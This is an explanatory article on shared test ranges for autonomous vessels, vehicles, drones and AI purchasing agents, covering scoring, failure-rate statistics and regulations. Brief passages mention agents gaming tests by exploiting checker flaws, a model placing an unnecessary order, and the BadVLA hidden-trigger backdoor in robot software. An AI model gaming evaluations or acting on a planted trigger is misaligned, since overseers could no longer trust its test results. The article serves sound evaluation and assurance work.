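# Shared test ranges for autonomous ships, vehicles, drones and AI agents

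## What a shared test range is

A test range is a bounded physical or simulated setting where people test autonomous systems under known conditions, with instruments that record what happens and rules about who may do what. One example is a marked-off stretch of fjord where engineers send out a crewless boat and track it by radar from the shore. Another is a simulated company on a server where an AI agent does the purchasing. Many firms keep a test range for their own products. A shared range is open to many developers on published terms, as the fjord would be if any boatbuilder could book a day on it.

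Norway's authorities designated the Trondheim fjord for trials of unmanned ships in 2016. Until then, only cars had had such areas, according to the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *World's first test area for autonomous ships opened*. Drones also have shared ranges, and one is planned for AI agents. *Scaling Trust*, a programme of ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, plans to open a site in early 2027 where agents will run small businesses while rival teams attack them.

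Physical ranges have several names. A proving ground is a closed road network for testing vehicles, where an automated car might, for example, encounter a dummy pedestrian at a crossing. Some proving grounds also have real people on site. Zenzic's *UTAC-Culham Urban Testbed*, a description of one British site, lists the 2,000 adults inside the secure perimeter among the site's attractions, since cars can encounter people who behave naturally. A drone corridor is a defined stretch of airspace, with ground equipment, in which drones may fly beyond the operator's sight, for example to carry blood samples between a hospital and a laboratory.

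A simulation replaces the real place with a computer model, so a virtual boat can meet a virtual ferry a thousand times overnight. A digital twin is a simulation of a real site that is updated with live or recorded measurements to match it, such as a model harbour that shows this morning's ships where radar found them. The definition in the US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) also requires that the model predict, and that information flow both ways between model and original. Software companies use the term more loosely. Era by Eon, the product behind *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), is labelled a "digital twin of a company", but it is only a simulation because its generator invents the company and there is no real firm to match.

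An AI agent is software that uses a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text) to plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. An everyday example is an agent that notices the printer paper is low, compares suppliers and places the order. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent does this "with little to no human oversight", which is much of the reason to test it first where mistakes are harmless.

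### A test run with a boat

Suppose a firm wants to know whether its small autonomous workboat keeps clear of other vessels. The firm applies to the range and states the boat's operating conditions, which are the places, weather, traffic, tasks and users it intends the boat for. In this case, the firm intends the boat for sheltered harbours, in daylight, in waves under a metre. The range's staff agree a date, make sure somebody can stop the boat remotely, and set a scenario, which is one test situation with a specified starting state, other parties and pass criteria.

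For boats, the obvious source of scenarios is the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which distinguish overtaking, meeting head-on and crossing. In a crossing, one vessel must give way, with early and substantial action, and the other must stand on, which means holding its course and speed. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) sets out the limits of the duty to stand on. The stand-on vessel may manoeuvre once the other is plainly failing to act, and must do so when the other can no longer prevent the collision alone. The staff choose a simple crossing. A crewed launch will approach from the workboat's right and carry straight on. Because the launch is on its right, the workboat must give way. *Integrating a Digital Twin Concept in the Zero Emission Sea Transporter (ZEST)* (2024) describes similar encounters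 in software, where engineers steered a white copy of their vessel while a red copy went straight ahead without reacting.

Setting the pass mark is harder, because the regulations date from the 1970s and address human seafarers. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) points out that the 41 rules lack measurable quantities for judging whether a manoeuvre complied, so the staff have to supply numbers. They might require the workboat to start its turn at least 500 metres away, to turn by at least 30 degrees so that the launch's crew can see it, and to pass behind the launch with 150 metres to spare. Another range could pick other numbers and fail the same boat. The wording of the rules can also be misread. The ZEST engineers took Rule 13 to require an overtaking vessel to hold its course and speed while passing safely, but the rule requires the overtaking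 vessel to keep out of the other's way.

On the day, the workboat's cameras and radar detect the launch, its software calculates where the two tracks will cross, and the workboat turns right and passes behind the launch. Meanwhile, the range staff record both vessels' positions using the range's own radar and positioning receivers they have fixed to the hulls. This independent record is called ground truth, and the staff check the workboat's log against it because the log can be wrong. For example, if the workboat's radar put the launch in the wrong place, the log might show a gap of 200 metres when the true gap was 120.

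Getting such a record is a job for measurement specialists. NPL, Britain's national measurement laboratory, opened the first stage of a sensor and weather range at Plymouth in February 2026 with the Ministry of Defence, the Met Office and local partners. It wants to measure how well sensors work in British coastal conditions and how their errors affect a vessel's decisions. It also wants to use the ground truth to correct simulations. Underwater tracking uses different instruments. Plymouth Marine Laboratory's *Innovation underwater* (2026) describes tracking with nodes on the seabed.

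The firm then receives a report with both tracks, the closest distance, the time of the turn, the weather and a verdict on each criterion. One successful run is weak evidence, so the staff repeat the encounter at other angles and speeds.

### A test run with an AI agent

Now suppose another firm sells an AI agent that does the purchasing for small manufacturers. The firm applies too, and gets a network address instead of a berth. ERP-Bench is a good model of what happens next. It is a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks that Rana and Ivanov (*Anchor*, 2026) built with help from ten practitioners. Anyone can download it, so it has no application stage, but it has the other stages of a run.

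Each task starts a fresh copy of Odoo, a program that real firms use to manage stock, orders, suppliers and invoices. The copy is filled with the records of an invented company, so every agent begins from the same state. In one of Rana and Ivanov's examples, two customers have each ordered 10 units of a product. The warehouse holds 5, and two suppliers offer the rest at the same price and delivery time. The agent has to look up the stock, work out that 15 units are missing and order them in time for both deadlines. It may use either supplier and give the 5 units in stock to either customer. Some of the company's rules are in the instruction, and the agent has to find the others in the records.

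Ground truth here is the final state of the database. When the agent stops, a checking program scores the records, regardless of how the agent produced them. The agent can earn up to 100 points: 25 for obeying the task's constraints, 60 for how close the result comes to the best possible one, and 15 for linking each purchase to the sale it serves. A mathematical solver finds the best possible result, usually the lowest spending, in advance. An agent that breaks even one explicit constraint loses the 60 and the 15 points.

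In one failed run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, operating Odoo by mouse and keyboard, noted that it should accept only one of the waiting customer orders and that the stock seemed to cover it. It then created a purchase order anyway, saying this was "not strictly necessary, but being explicit is important". Someone grading the reasoning might have given it some credit, even though the order would have left the company with goods it did not need.

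Across 15,000 trials with models from the spring of 2026, agents obeyed every constraint in 25.9% and reached the best possible result in 17.4%. Those models are no longer the strongest, and the set-up had a large effect that the averages don't show. GPT-5.5 earned a perfect score in 36.5% of attempts when it could write code that accessed Odoo directly, but in only 7.7% when it had to work from screenshots. The score therefore reflects both the model and its tools, much as the workboat's result reflects both the boat and its radar.

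A range also has to test its own instruments. At sea that means calibrating the radar. Rana and Ivanov checked their scoring by running an agent that does nothing, which should score zero, and replaying the solver's answer, which should get full marks. Both scored as expected on all 300 tasks. They cite an earlier finding that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a well-known customer-service test, because the checker accepts empty responses.

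In some ways the mock company is a better test range than a physical one. Its records are exact, and testers can restart it from an identical state, which they can't do with wind and waves. Its designers can also hide the answer completely. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), a simulated workplace where the agent has to discover what needs doing, the agent sees evidence and colleagues' requests but never the ground truth. However, the record covers only what ends up in the database. Rana and Ivanov leave out negotiation, persuasion and anything else whose outcome isn't stored there. Designers also have to simulate any other people in the scenario, as in *TheAgentCompany* (2024), an early mock software firm where language models played the colleagues.

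### Helping developers and informing outsiders

The workboat's builder and the harbour master want different things from the same test session. The builder wants development testing, which exists to improve the system. That means as many runs as possible, full logs, an engineer on hand who can explain what went wrong, and nobody else watching the failures. The harbour master wants evidence for deciding whether to let the boat in. That requires a fixed version of the boat, encounters the builder has not rehearsed, a judge with no stake in the result, and a count of all the runs, including the bad ones.

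Operators tend to offer both development testing and evidence of safety. The British vehicle sites in Zenzic's *CAM Testbed UK* provide the environments in which evidence of safety "is built", and the same network aims to cut the cost and complexity of validation for innovators. FBK's *Europe launches massive AI test facilities* (2023), the launch announcement for the EU's shared sites for AI and robotics, describes policymakers observing facilities whose customers are developers. Combining the two is reasonable because instruments are expensive and the people who can find a fault for a developer could also find it for a regulator.

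But the two jobs interfere with each other. It is sensible engineering for the firm to try the same crossing twenty times, adjusting the software until the boat passes, but the harbour master learns very little from the twentieth run about any other crossing. Confidentiality is another difficulty, since developers will bring half-working prototypes only to a range that keeps them confidential. A range that has advised a developer also acquires some interest in the product's success. LNE, the French testing laboratory that coordinates its country's partners in three of the EU facilities, offers help with writing a system's specifications and planning its evaluation, as well as testing and certification. The same people need not provide all of these services to one client, but anyone relying on the certificate would want to know whether they did.

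A trial from August 2026 shows that a test can do one of the two jobs without the other. AVERI, an outside auditor, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google was not allowed to see, and AVERI could not see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone graded the run and gave Google a confidential report, and no safety score was published. Hiding the questions made the result much better evidence than a rehearsed test would have been, but a hospital or regulator considering Gemini could not use it because the report was confidential.

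### What makes a range public

Sponsors often describe ranges as close to public infrastructure. In the call for the European Commission's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facility (TEF) for the energy sector*, such facilities are to become "common resources open to all the players". A range can be public in any of four senses without being public in the others.

Public funding is the easiest kind to see. The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* reports joint spending of over €220 million by the Commission and member states on four projects, in farming, health, manufacturing and cities.

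Open access means that any developer who meets the published terms can use the range, though prices can differ between developers. For example, any organisation in Europe that develops suitable products can apply to LNE for a test, but only start-ups and small or medium-sized firms in the EU can get the discount.

Neutral operation means that whoever runs the range has no stake in who does well on it. The early ranges are less neutral. Kongsberg's *Test site for autonomous vessels* (2016) declares the Trondheim fjord open to "anyone seeking knowledge about autonomous shipping", and lists two Kongsberg companies and Maritime Robotics among the initiators. Few others had autonomous boats to test in 2016, so it is hard to see who else would have started the range, but a competitor might still hesitate to show a prototype there.

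Public results, the last of the four, are probably the rarest, because they drive customers away. A firm that uses a range to discover its failures does not want them published. The plan in ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) goes furthest. ARIA has earmarked about £10 million of public money, and anyone in the world may enter. A contractor will run the site while ARIA picks the challenges, and all results, including transcripts, will be released under a permissive licence "at some point". The plan's neutrality is still open to question, because ARIA also pays for some of the tools that the site will test, and one stated goal of the scoring is to show the programme's impact.

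### Four questions about any range

The value of any range's results depends on four things. One is who pays, because the payer has a say in which scenarios the staff run and who hears about the outcome.

Another is how representative the conditions are, meaning how closely the mix of test conditions matches the mix the system will meet in use. A later Norwegian fjord range, at Horten, is by design a "non-congested space", according to Kongsberg's *New Norwegian Autonomous Shipping Test-Bed Opens* (2017). That makes it suitable for first trials but unrepresentative of a busy port. Mock companies have a similar problem when language models play the customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) finds that these models are unreliable stand-ins for human users.

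Gaming means raising a test result without improving the quality the test should measure. A developer can game a test by tuning a boat to one crossing, and an agent can do so by exploiting a flaw in the checking program.

The remaining question is transfer, meaning how well results on the range predict results in open deployment, where the other people and systems are not part of a test. The workboat may pass forty staged crossings with a single cooperative launch, then on its first morning in a working harbour meet a ferry, two tugs and a dinghy whose skipper does not know Rule 15.

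## Deciding what the test must show

Forty clean crossings would show the harbour master that the workboat can give way to a launch, but not that it does so 99 times in 100, or that nobody could steer it onto the rocks by faking its satellite signal. Each claim needs a different test, so the people planning a test should write the claim down before they choose a range. A calm fjord with a radar and a launch is enough for testing crossings, but faking satellite signals requires a transmitter, a permit and a site where no other vessel will pick the signals up.

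Teams that choose a range before deciding what the test must show tend to test whatever the range does well. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides the case for using a system into a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. It warns that evidence collected without a claim meets paperwork requirements but doesn't inform anyone's judgment. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) gives the example of a simulator with adjustable weather. The simulator's rain setting provides no evidence about performance in rain until someone defines a test that measures how the sensors and controls respond.

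### Four kinds of claim

The easiest claim to prove is that a system can do a task, because one success confirmed by ground truth is enough. But when buyers say a system can do a task, they usually mean most of the time, and proving that takes more runs than people expect. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, describes a robot that succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, or 76%. At 95% confidence, that result supports only the claim that the true success rate is above 64%.

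What counts as doing the task also matters. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test that scores only the final outcome supports a different claim from one that scores how the system recovers from mistakes. ERP-Bench scores only the outcome, so full marks are evidence that an agent placed the right order, but not that it kept out of files it had no reason to open.

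A claim that the system obeys a rule is harder to test, because a single violation refutes it but no number of clean runs proves it. The tester needs a measurable version of the rule, like the 500 metres and 30 degrees for the workboat's turn. The tester also needs a record of the whole run, because the final state may not show a violation. For example, if an agent orders 10,000 units and cancels a minute later, the final stock figures may still look correct.

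The developer can also enforce the rule separately, for example with a small program that blocks any order above £5,000. The claim is then about the blocking program, which is much easier to test than the agent. Richard and colleagues think such checks can support narrow claims, though nobody can turn a goal like "buy sensibly" into such a check. The check also needs testing. Singh and colleagues, for example, describe a software stop command that waits in the same blocked queue as the commands it should stop.

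To show that the system fails less often than a stated rate, testers must count failures over many runs that resemble real use. Staged scenarios contain more trouble than ordinary days do, so their results must be weighted first. People often confuse the two numbers in such a claim. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned control software, distinguishes the failure rate, which is how much risk the user will accept, from the confidence level, which is how sure the tester is that the true rate is below that limit.

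The last kind of claim is that the system holds up against an adversary. Average results are a poor guide because the adversary chooses the conditions. Singh and colleagues cite BadVLA, an attack that plants a hidden trigger in the software controlling a robot arm. The arm can keep performing well on ordinary tasks and go wrong when the trigger object comes into view, so even a thousand runs without that object would not reveal the attack. The evidence has to come from capable people trying to break the system, and the claim has to include what they knew, what they could access and how long they had. Injecting whatever faults are convenient is often described as security testing, but it does not provide this evidence.

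### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. At any higher failure rate, n clean runs would be less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. *Physical AI* gives bounds of 13.9% for twenty clean runs and 5.8% for fifty. For the workboat's forty clean runs, the bound is about 7%.

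If an agent completes 300 purchasing runs without a failure, the bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. The seller could truthfully advertise a perfect score, but an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would produce 300 clean runs about one time in twenty. In a million purchases, that agent would fail about 10,000 times. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that operate networks, also calls for a few hundred runs per condition to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. If the 300 purchases are split equally among six kinds of order, each kind has only 50 runs and a bound of 5.8%.

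Failures make the test longer. To keep the bound at 1%, a tester who allows one failure needs 473 runs, and one who allows two needs 628, by the exact formula that *CORE-RL* uses. The tester has to fix the number of runs and allowed failures beforehand, because adding runs after a failure until the result looks acceptable makes the stated confidence wrong. Sequential tests allow early stopping by accounting for it in the calculation. *Physical AI* describes one that compares two robot controllers with up to 32% fewer trials.

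*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applies the same calculation to cars. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which automated cars would have to drive without a single death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. After each software update, somebody would have to decide whether the earlier miles still counted. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the equivalent figure is about 3.9 million miles. The choice of which failure to count can therefore change the miles required seventyfold. No proving ground is going to supply 275 million miles, and driving on one would differ from ordinary driving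 anyway.

All these figures hold only if the runs are independent. If the 300 purchasing runs were 30 requests, each repeated ten times, and the agent always did the same thing with the same request, the repeats would add nothing and the bound would be 3/30, or 10%. Most agents vary somewhat, so for them the bound is between 1% and 10%. A standard approximation from survey statistics is to divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of times each request is repeated and ρ is the correlation between the results of those repeats. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 300 runs count as about 55 independent runs and the bound is about 5.5%. A tester who has seen no failures can't estimate ρ from the results, so it is safer to use 300 different requests.

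Physical trials have similar links. *Physical AI* lists shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation. Forty crossings on one calm afternoon with one launch crew would have all three. Richard and colleagues argue that independence is less credible for agents because each step in a run depends on the one before. This dependence makes a single run unpredictable without linking it to other runs. Memory that persists between runs does link them, but testers can clear it.

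A shared model weakens a different claim, that two agents checking each other's work will rarely both be wrong. Two agents that each fail 1% of the time will both fail one time in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) treats it as established that agents built on the same model can fail together, and gives ways to calculate the reliability of groups of agents without assuming independence.

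### How the UN combines evidence for automated driving

Since test driving alone can't settle a claim about deaths, the UN's vehicle regulators use a "multi-pillar" method that combines several kinds of evidence. The table shows how each part applies to one hazard, another car cutting in sharply.

| Part of the method | What happens for a cut-in | What a range can supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario catalogue | Lists cut-ins by gap, speed and weather | Measured examples to add to the list |
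| Audit | Inspectors examine how the manufacturer finds and fixes faults | Test records for the inspectors |
| Simulation | The manufacturer runs thousands of variations | Measurements for checking the simulator |
| Track tests | The car meets a few dozen staged cut-ins | The whole test |
| Road tests | The car drives in ordinary traffic | Nothing, unless the range includes public roads |
| In-service monitoring | The manufacturer reports incidents after sale | A place to reconstruct incidents |

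The parts can't replace one another. In a simulator, testers can vary the gap by a centimetre at a time, but they can't establish how quickly the real brakes respond. They can establish that on the track, but only for the cut-ins that somebody thought to stage.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules that put this method into legal form. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One version is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries can write into their own law. It requires a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after deployment, and virtual, track and road testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle rules. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the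 vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The other version is UN Regulation No. 185, under which national authorities approve types of car, bus, lorry and some lighter vehicles.

Track results play a modest part in both. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that amendments proposed in June refer to "confirmatory" track testing and require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Track days at a range therefore give carmakers only part of their safety argument, and are more valuable if the results also help to check the simulator.

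Reports differ on when the rules take effect. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives an expected date about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The dates may apply to different versions of the rules, which follow different legal procedures.

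The EU has had its own rules since 2022, when it began approving driverless vehicles in small series for specific uses. The European Commission says the assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" relevant to each use. An amendment that came into force on 24 March 2026 removed the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

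A seller of purchasing agents could assemble a similar set of evidence. The mock company would serve as the simulator, a copy of a customer's real system with payments disconnected as the track, and a pilot in which an employee approves every order as the road test. An agent range could supply more of this evidence than a proving ground can, because the agent uses the same kind of software in the copy as it will at work. It still couldn't supply the audit or the monitoring.

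### Matching the evidence to the claim

Singh and colleagues argue that when evidence is combined, strong evidence in one part can't make up for weak evidence in another. They begin by splitting each claim in two. The first half states what happened on the range, which is that the system had a particular property over the tested scenarios, along with the environment, assumptions, measurements and amount of uncertainty. The second half states what the result should mean in deployment, and it holds only as far as the assumptions do.

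A reviewer then draws up an evidence profile for the deployment half. The framework has fifteen dimensions, such as the realism of the sensors, the accuracy of the timing, the completeness of the records and any comparison with field results. The reviewer picks the dimensions necessary to the claim and grades each Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent. The claim D gets the lowest of those grades, L(D) = min e(d), where e(d) is the grade on necessary dimension d.

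They apply this to agents tested in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two simulated settings where agents use websites and software tools. The records can be complete and the runs repeatable, which earns Strong grades. But nothing in those tests shows that permission controls would contain an agent with real access, so the grade is Absent when someone uses a high score to claim that an agent is safe to use with real accounts. The same records can support the narrower claim that the agent completes tasks with the permissions it had in the test. For a driving program tested in a simulator called CARLA, the claim of safe city driving is graded Weak, and would stay Weak after another million simulated miles, because nobody in the example has measured hardware timing or compared the results with real roads.

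The rule is deliberately crude. It doesn't give a probability of safety, and Strong grades on every dimension don't prove that the claim is true. The grades also depend on judgment and on who decides which dimensions are necessary. A seller who makes that decision can improve the grade by leaving out attacks. Singh and colleagues forbid dropping a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, but enforcing that would require an independent reviewer.

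Richard and colleagues reach a similar position for military systems. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions that hold less well for AI agents, including that testers can specify the inputs, that repeated trials are independent and that results stay valid until somebody changes the system. In one of their examples, an agent that reassigns military units might move a maintenance team or, an hour before an attack, the unit screening the main force. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both under "reassignment" and might sample only the harmless one. In another example, an agent tracks shipping across several watches and carries its own guesses forward along with the observations. Its behaviour changes even though the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

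Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods can't justify broad claims about such a system's overall behaviour. If the methods mature, they could support narrower claims: that the agent is fit for one bounded role, that testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks fine, that a separate check stops specified actions, and that variation between runs stays within a measured range. The researchers inferred from how agents work that they strain testing methods, but did not measure this in trials, and classified programmes may have better methods. Even so, their advice to give test evidence an expiry date and a named owner takes little effort to follow and would suit a civilian range just as well.

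### Writing the claim

A usable claim can be written in six steps, before anybody books a range.

1. Name the decision that the result will inform and the person who will take it.
2. Identify the system exactly, including its version, tools, permissions and any memory it starts with.
3. State the operating conditions and how the testers will draw runs from them.
4. Define failure so that two people reading the same record would agree, and say which record they will read.
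5. Fix the acceptable failure rate, the confidence level, the number of runs and the number of failures allowed. For a claim about an adversary, fix the attacker's knowledge, access and time.
6. List what the test leaves out, what would make the result expire and who must then repeat the test.

Take the claim "Our purchasing agent is safe and reliable for small manufacturers." No test could refute it, because it defines neither failure nor the conditions. For a manufacturer deciding whether to let the agent place routine orders unsupervised, a testable version might read:

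*Version 3.2 of the agent, which starts each run with an empty memory and can place orders but not pay for them, breaks a written purchasing rule in fewer than 1% of routine restocking requests from manufacturers with under 50 staff, at 95% confidence. The test uses 300 requests, one from each of 300 mock companies, which the range builds from the records of real firms picked at random. Any order that breaks a rule is a failure, even if the agent later cancels it, and range staff check the full transaction log. The agent passes only with no failures. The claim does not cover suppliers who try to deceive the agent. It expires after six months, or when the seller changes the model, instructions or tools, and the seller must then repeat the test.*

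An agent that breaks a rule in 0.2% of requests would fail this test about 45% of the time. A seller who believes its agent is that good could agree beforehand to a test that uses 628 companies and allows up to two failures. An agent that good would pass about 87% of the time.

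## Choosing a site for ships, vehicles and drones

Once the claim is written down, it rules out most sites. Testing whether the workboat gives way in choppy water requires real waves, and testing whether a car stops for a child who runs into the road requires a road kept clear of real children. The main physical options are sea areas, closed tracks, and drone sites and corridors. They differ most in how much the operator controls. A track operator controls nearly everything except the weather. At sea, the staff can pick the day and hire a launch, but they can't control the tide or passing yachts. In the air, a regulator can keep other aircraft out, but the drone still has to cope with the wind.

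### Sea areas

Norway picked its first three test areas for different reasons. The Norwegian Coastal Authority designated the Trondheimsfjord on 30 September 2016, according to Kongsberg's *World's First Official Test Bed for Autonomous Shipping Opens in Norway*. Poseidon Navigation, a marine navigation company, says the fjord is safe for trials partly because vessel traffic is light, and mentions the maritime expertise nearby. Fourteen shipyards and twenty shipping companies work near Storfjord, a 110-kilometre fjord on the west coast, and builders were already testing new and converted ships there, according to Offshore Energy's *Norway Sets Up Second Test Area for Unmanned Ships*. The third area, at Horten, is next to a Kongsberg Maritime facility. Kongsberg set up the area with the town, a university college, the ship classification company DNV GL and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

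These reasons are sensible, but none concerns measurement. A designated fjord is mainly water where the authorities have agreed to trials, so a visiting team should find out early whether it must bring its own tracking equipment. Because traffic is light, somebody also has to supply a second vessel to test an encounter. When the partners signed the Trondheim agreement, guests watched a staged meeting between an autonomous ship and *Gunnerus*, a research vessel belonging to the university NTNU, according to the Norwegian Maritime Authority.

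Smart Sound Plymouth, in south-west England, has more equipment. It covers over 1,000 square kilometres and has a high-speed network above the surface that Plymouth Marine Laboratory (2026) describes as "military-encrypted". A defence contractor would have to ask what data the network may carry.

Part of the water is a working naval port. Its naval authority, the King's Harbour Master, has introduced a network of operating areas for uncrewed vessels, with guidelines and a registration process. Few other British ports have anything comparable, according to PML Applications' *Wave-propelled PML Pioneer becomes the first autonomous vessel designated*.

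The sensor and weather range that NPL and its partners opened in Plymouth Sound in February 2026 is still small. Its first instruments are on the Breakwater Fort, and later phases will add more across a wider area and under water. The Met Office handles the weather and ocean data. NPL also plans a digital twin of the Sound that tracks traffic in real time.

Testers can use such a range to distinguish two kinds of failure that look identical from the shore. If the workboat doesn't turn, it may have failed to detect the launch, or detected it and misjudged the crossing. The first fault calls for work on the radar or cameras, and the second for work on the steering software. NPL records traffic in the Sound to compare it with what an autonomous vessel "observes", according to *Supporting the National Physical Laboratory’s (NPL) Maritime Autonomy Assurance Testbed (MAAT) deployment* (2025) by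 Cambridge Pixel, which supplies the recording software.

The underwater part of Smart Sound took three years to develop, in a project led by the University of Plymouth. Its first major test, in June 2026, used small underwater vehicles made by Seaber and ecoSUB, as Marine Technology News' *UK Subsea Trials Site Completes First Major Test* reports. Visitors onshore watched live tracking and data that the vehicles sent through a crewless surface vessel. The trial tested the range more than the vehicles, and the project team was still looking for partners for further trials.

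### Staging and scoring a crossing

The staff want the workboat and the launch to start on a collision course, because otherwise the workboat would have nothing to avoid. If both vessels travel at 5 metres a second (about 10 knots) on tracks that cross at right angles, and each starts 1,000 metres from the crossing point, they will collide after 200 seconds unless one of them changes course or speed.

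In practice the launch will arrive early or late. The staff can calculate the effect from the launch's position relative to the workboat, **r**, and its relative velocity, **v**. If neither vessel turns, they are closest after t = −(**r**·**v**)/|**v**|² seconds, at a distance of |**r** + **v**t|. A launch that runs 20 seconds early will clear the workboat by 71 metres. At 43 seconds early the gap is 152 metres, so the workboat would pass behind the launch and meet the 150-metre criterion even with its collision-avoidance software switched off. The staff should therefore use the tracks up to the moment the workboat acts to calculate what the gap would have been without a turn. They might discard any run where that gap exceeds 50 metres, which allows the launch to be about 14 seconds early or late.

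The example range required the workboat to start turning at least 500 metres away, to turn by at least 30 degrees and to pass 150 metres clear. When both vessels have the same speed and the workboat turns instantly, the closest distance is R·sin(θ/2), where R is the separation at the turn and θ is the angle. A 30-degree turn at 500 metres gives only 129 metres, so a boat that barely meets the first two criteria fails the third. To pass, it has to turn by 35 degrees at 500 metres or start a 30-degree turn at about 580 metres. Staff who do this calculation beforehand will know which criterion is hardest to meet.

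The turn also needs a definition. Waves swing a small boat's bow by several degrees, so the staff might count the turn as starting at the first change of more than 10 degrees that the boat then maintains. The criterion also needs a time limit, because a boat that reaches 30 degrees in six slow steps should fail. The rules of the sea discourage a series of small alterations because the other crew may not notice them.

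Measurement error also affects the recorded gap between vessels. If each vessel's recorded position could be wrong by 10 metres, a measured gap of 155 metres could really be 135. The staff can fit better positioning receivers or require a measured gap of 170 metres, but they have to choose before the run.

A full set of encounters would include the reverse case, where the launch approaches from the left and fails to give way. The workboat must hold its course and then act, so it can fail by turning too soon as well as too late. The staff might require it to hold course until the launch is 600 metres away and to act before the distance falls to 300 metres. This encounter is harder to run than the first because the launch's crew must keep approaching a boat that may not avoid them, and they need an agreed distance at which to turn away themselves.

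### Closed tracks

A closed track makes this kind of staging much easier. *Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Webster, Smith and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 30 American sites for the US Army, which wanted to build its own. The survey used only public sources because developers are secretive, so it is a better guide to what each site has than to how well it works.

The University of Michigan opened Mcity, a 32-acre mock town, in 2015. It has building fronts, railway crossings, faded road markings, graffiti on road signs and an overpass that blocks satellite and wireless signals. Staff can control the traffic lights and other equipment from a phone or laptop, and a positioning system supplies ground truth. Companies and the government use the site, according to Fortune (2024). In October 2024, Mcity announced that researchers could use it remotely.

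The American Center for Mobility, also in Michigan, suits tests at higher speeds. It occupies 500 acres of a former General Motors site and has a 2.5-mile highway loop, a three-level interchange and roads built for 50 to 65 miles an hour. In its 700-foot tunnel, a car loses satellite positioning and has to rely on its own sensors. The operator can also make snow and wet or ice the road, and customers can lay out eight acres as they like. Developers can test roundabouts at Mcity, but they need a site like this one to test how a car joins a motorway.

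Weather can also force a choice between sites, because no single track can offer both a northern Minnesota winter and Arizona heat outdoors. Automotive Enviro Testing, in northern Minnesota, has 23 winter courses and rooms cooled to −40°F, while Ford's proving ground in Arizona has extreme heat and sun.

Tracks also differ in who else is on the road. At Castle, a former air force base that Waymo leased for its own tests, employees drove the other cars, rode bicycles and played pedestrians, which makes tests easier to repeat. Curiosity Lab in Georgia has a 1.5-mile test route in a technology park where people live and work, so its tests include behaviour that nobody scripted.

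Britain's network, CAM Testbed UK, has included both HORIBA MIRA's closed track near Nuneaton and a group of public streets in London, so a developer can move from one to the other. Singapore's CETRAN circuit, which opened in 2017, is much smaller, at about two hectares. It has a rain machine, and vehicles take an assessment there before trials on public roads.

### What became of the ten American proving grounds

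A government designation is an incomplete guide to choosing a track, because it can leave out relevant sites. On 19 January 2017 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2017) designated ten automated vehicle proving grounds from over 60 applicants, but Mcity was not among them. The ten included the American Center for Mobility and GoMentum Station, a former naval weapons depot in California with nearly 20 miles of roads, as well as a US Army test centre, a turnpike authority and partnerships in Texas and Florida.

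The U.S. Department of Transportation had asked for applications only two months earlier. It looked for safety planning, compliance with the law, and a commitment to open data and to sharing information, including the results of objective tests. Applicants also had to be ready to open by January 2018. The ten selected applicants were to form a "Community of Practice" and publish what they learned about testing safely.

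The designation lasted less than 21 months. In *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, a policy document of 4 October 2018, the U.S. Department of Transportation, by then under a new administration, stopped recognising the ten sites. It reasoned that testing had spread to many locations and that it had no need to favour some of them or "pick winners and losers".

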